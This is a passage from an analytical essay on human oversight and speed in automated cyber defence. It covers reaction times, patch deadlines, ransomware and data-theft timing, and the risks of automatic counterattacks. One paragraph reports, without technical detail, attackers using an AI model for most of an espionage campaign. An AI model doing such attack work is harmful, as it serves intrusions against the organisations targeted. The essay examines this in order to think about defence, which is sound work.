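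The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is good evidence that people can take much longer to understand an automated system than to act on it. Several faults and automatic safety responses followed one another within 13 seconds. CNAS recounts that the operators reacted quickly, but took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another valve was stuck open.

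Kallberg's research note, however, contains no times or measurements, and no example of a force that has crossed the barrier. Kallberg also assumes that the faster side still understands the situation, without explaining how. The attacker's officers think no faster than the defender's, so they too would have to rely on software to understand events. A defender who understands nothing can still disconnect an important network. That may do a lot of damage, but it contradicts the claim that he can no longer act with any effect.

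### The case for automated cyber defence

The May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes a more practical case for speed. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry project that tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The project expects it to reach one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028.

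AI tools can now find software flaws and write patches, which usually go to a person for review. One essay argues that this review may take longer than an attacker needs, and that mistakes in cyber defence are generally less serious than mistakes with lethal weapons. It calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

The argument is strong for some defensive steps, but the tracker records the first known attack anywhere. Most organisations won't be the first victim, so these dates aren't deadlines for each of them. The later milestones are forecasts.

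Suppose that software needs ten hours to prepare, test and install a patch. If the attack comes after 24 hours, that leaves 14 hours, enough for a two-hour human review. If it comes after one hour, the patch will be nine hours late even without a review. In that case, the organisation would do better to let software switch off the vulnerable feature within seconds, and then have people check the patch properly.

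Reviewers may also fail for reasons unrelated to speed. A Cipher Brief article describes a Microsoft programme, reported by ProPublica in 2025, in which engineers in China maintained American government cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' changes but often lacked the skill to understand them, so more time would have helped little without more training.

### Fast requests in slow campaigns

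A cyber campaign can include thousands of quick actions and still last for days. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its Claude model for 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and later corrected it. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign.

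The attackers therefore kept human approval in the outer loop while software ran the inner one. Suppose such a campaign takes five days and its operators spend an hour on each of five decisions. Those decisions take about 4 percent of the time, so removing the people would hardly speed it up. The defenders couldn't approve or veto several requests a second either, but they don't need to judge each request to stop the campaign.

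How long defenders have to respond depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Suppose malicious software encrypts 100 files a second on a laptop that holds 60,000, so it will finish in ten minutes. If a program disconnects the laptop from the network and stops the software after two seconds, the software will have encrypted 200 files. If the program has to wait five minutes for an analyst's approval, the software will have encrypted 30,000. An employee might lose an hour's work to a false alarm, so it makes sense to let the program act and have a person check afterwards.

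If a spy explores a network for three days before copying a database, an analyst who notices him on the first day has about two days to find out what he is doing and decide how to remove him. If nobody notices until he starts copying 100 gigabytes at 100 megabytes per second, the defenders have about 17 minutes before the copy finishes. The spy works at the same speed in both cases, and the defenders have less time in the second only because they detected him later. Earlier detection would give them more time than faster approval could.

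Automatic counterattacks are much harder to justify than automatic blocking. A program that disconnects its own side's laptop doesn't harm anyone else's computers, so it is unlikely to start the kind of exchange Scharre fears. A program that attacks the apparent source might hit a hospital whose computers the attacker has taken over, and the hospital's country might respond. Identifying the attacker can take days, but once the defenders have cut the connection, they can usually wait that long before a person decides whether to strike back.
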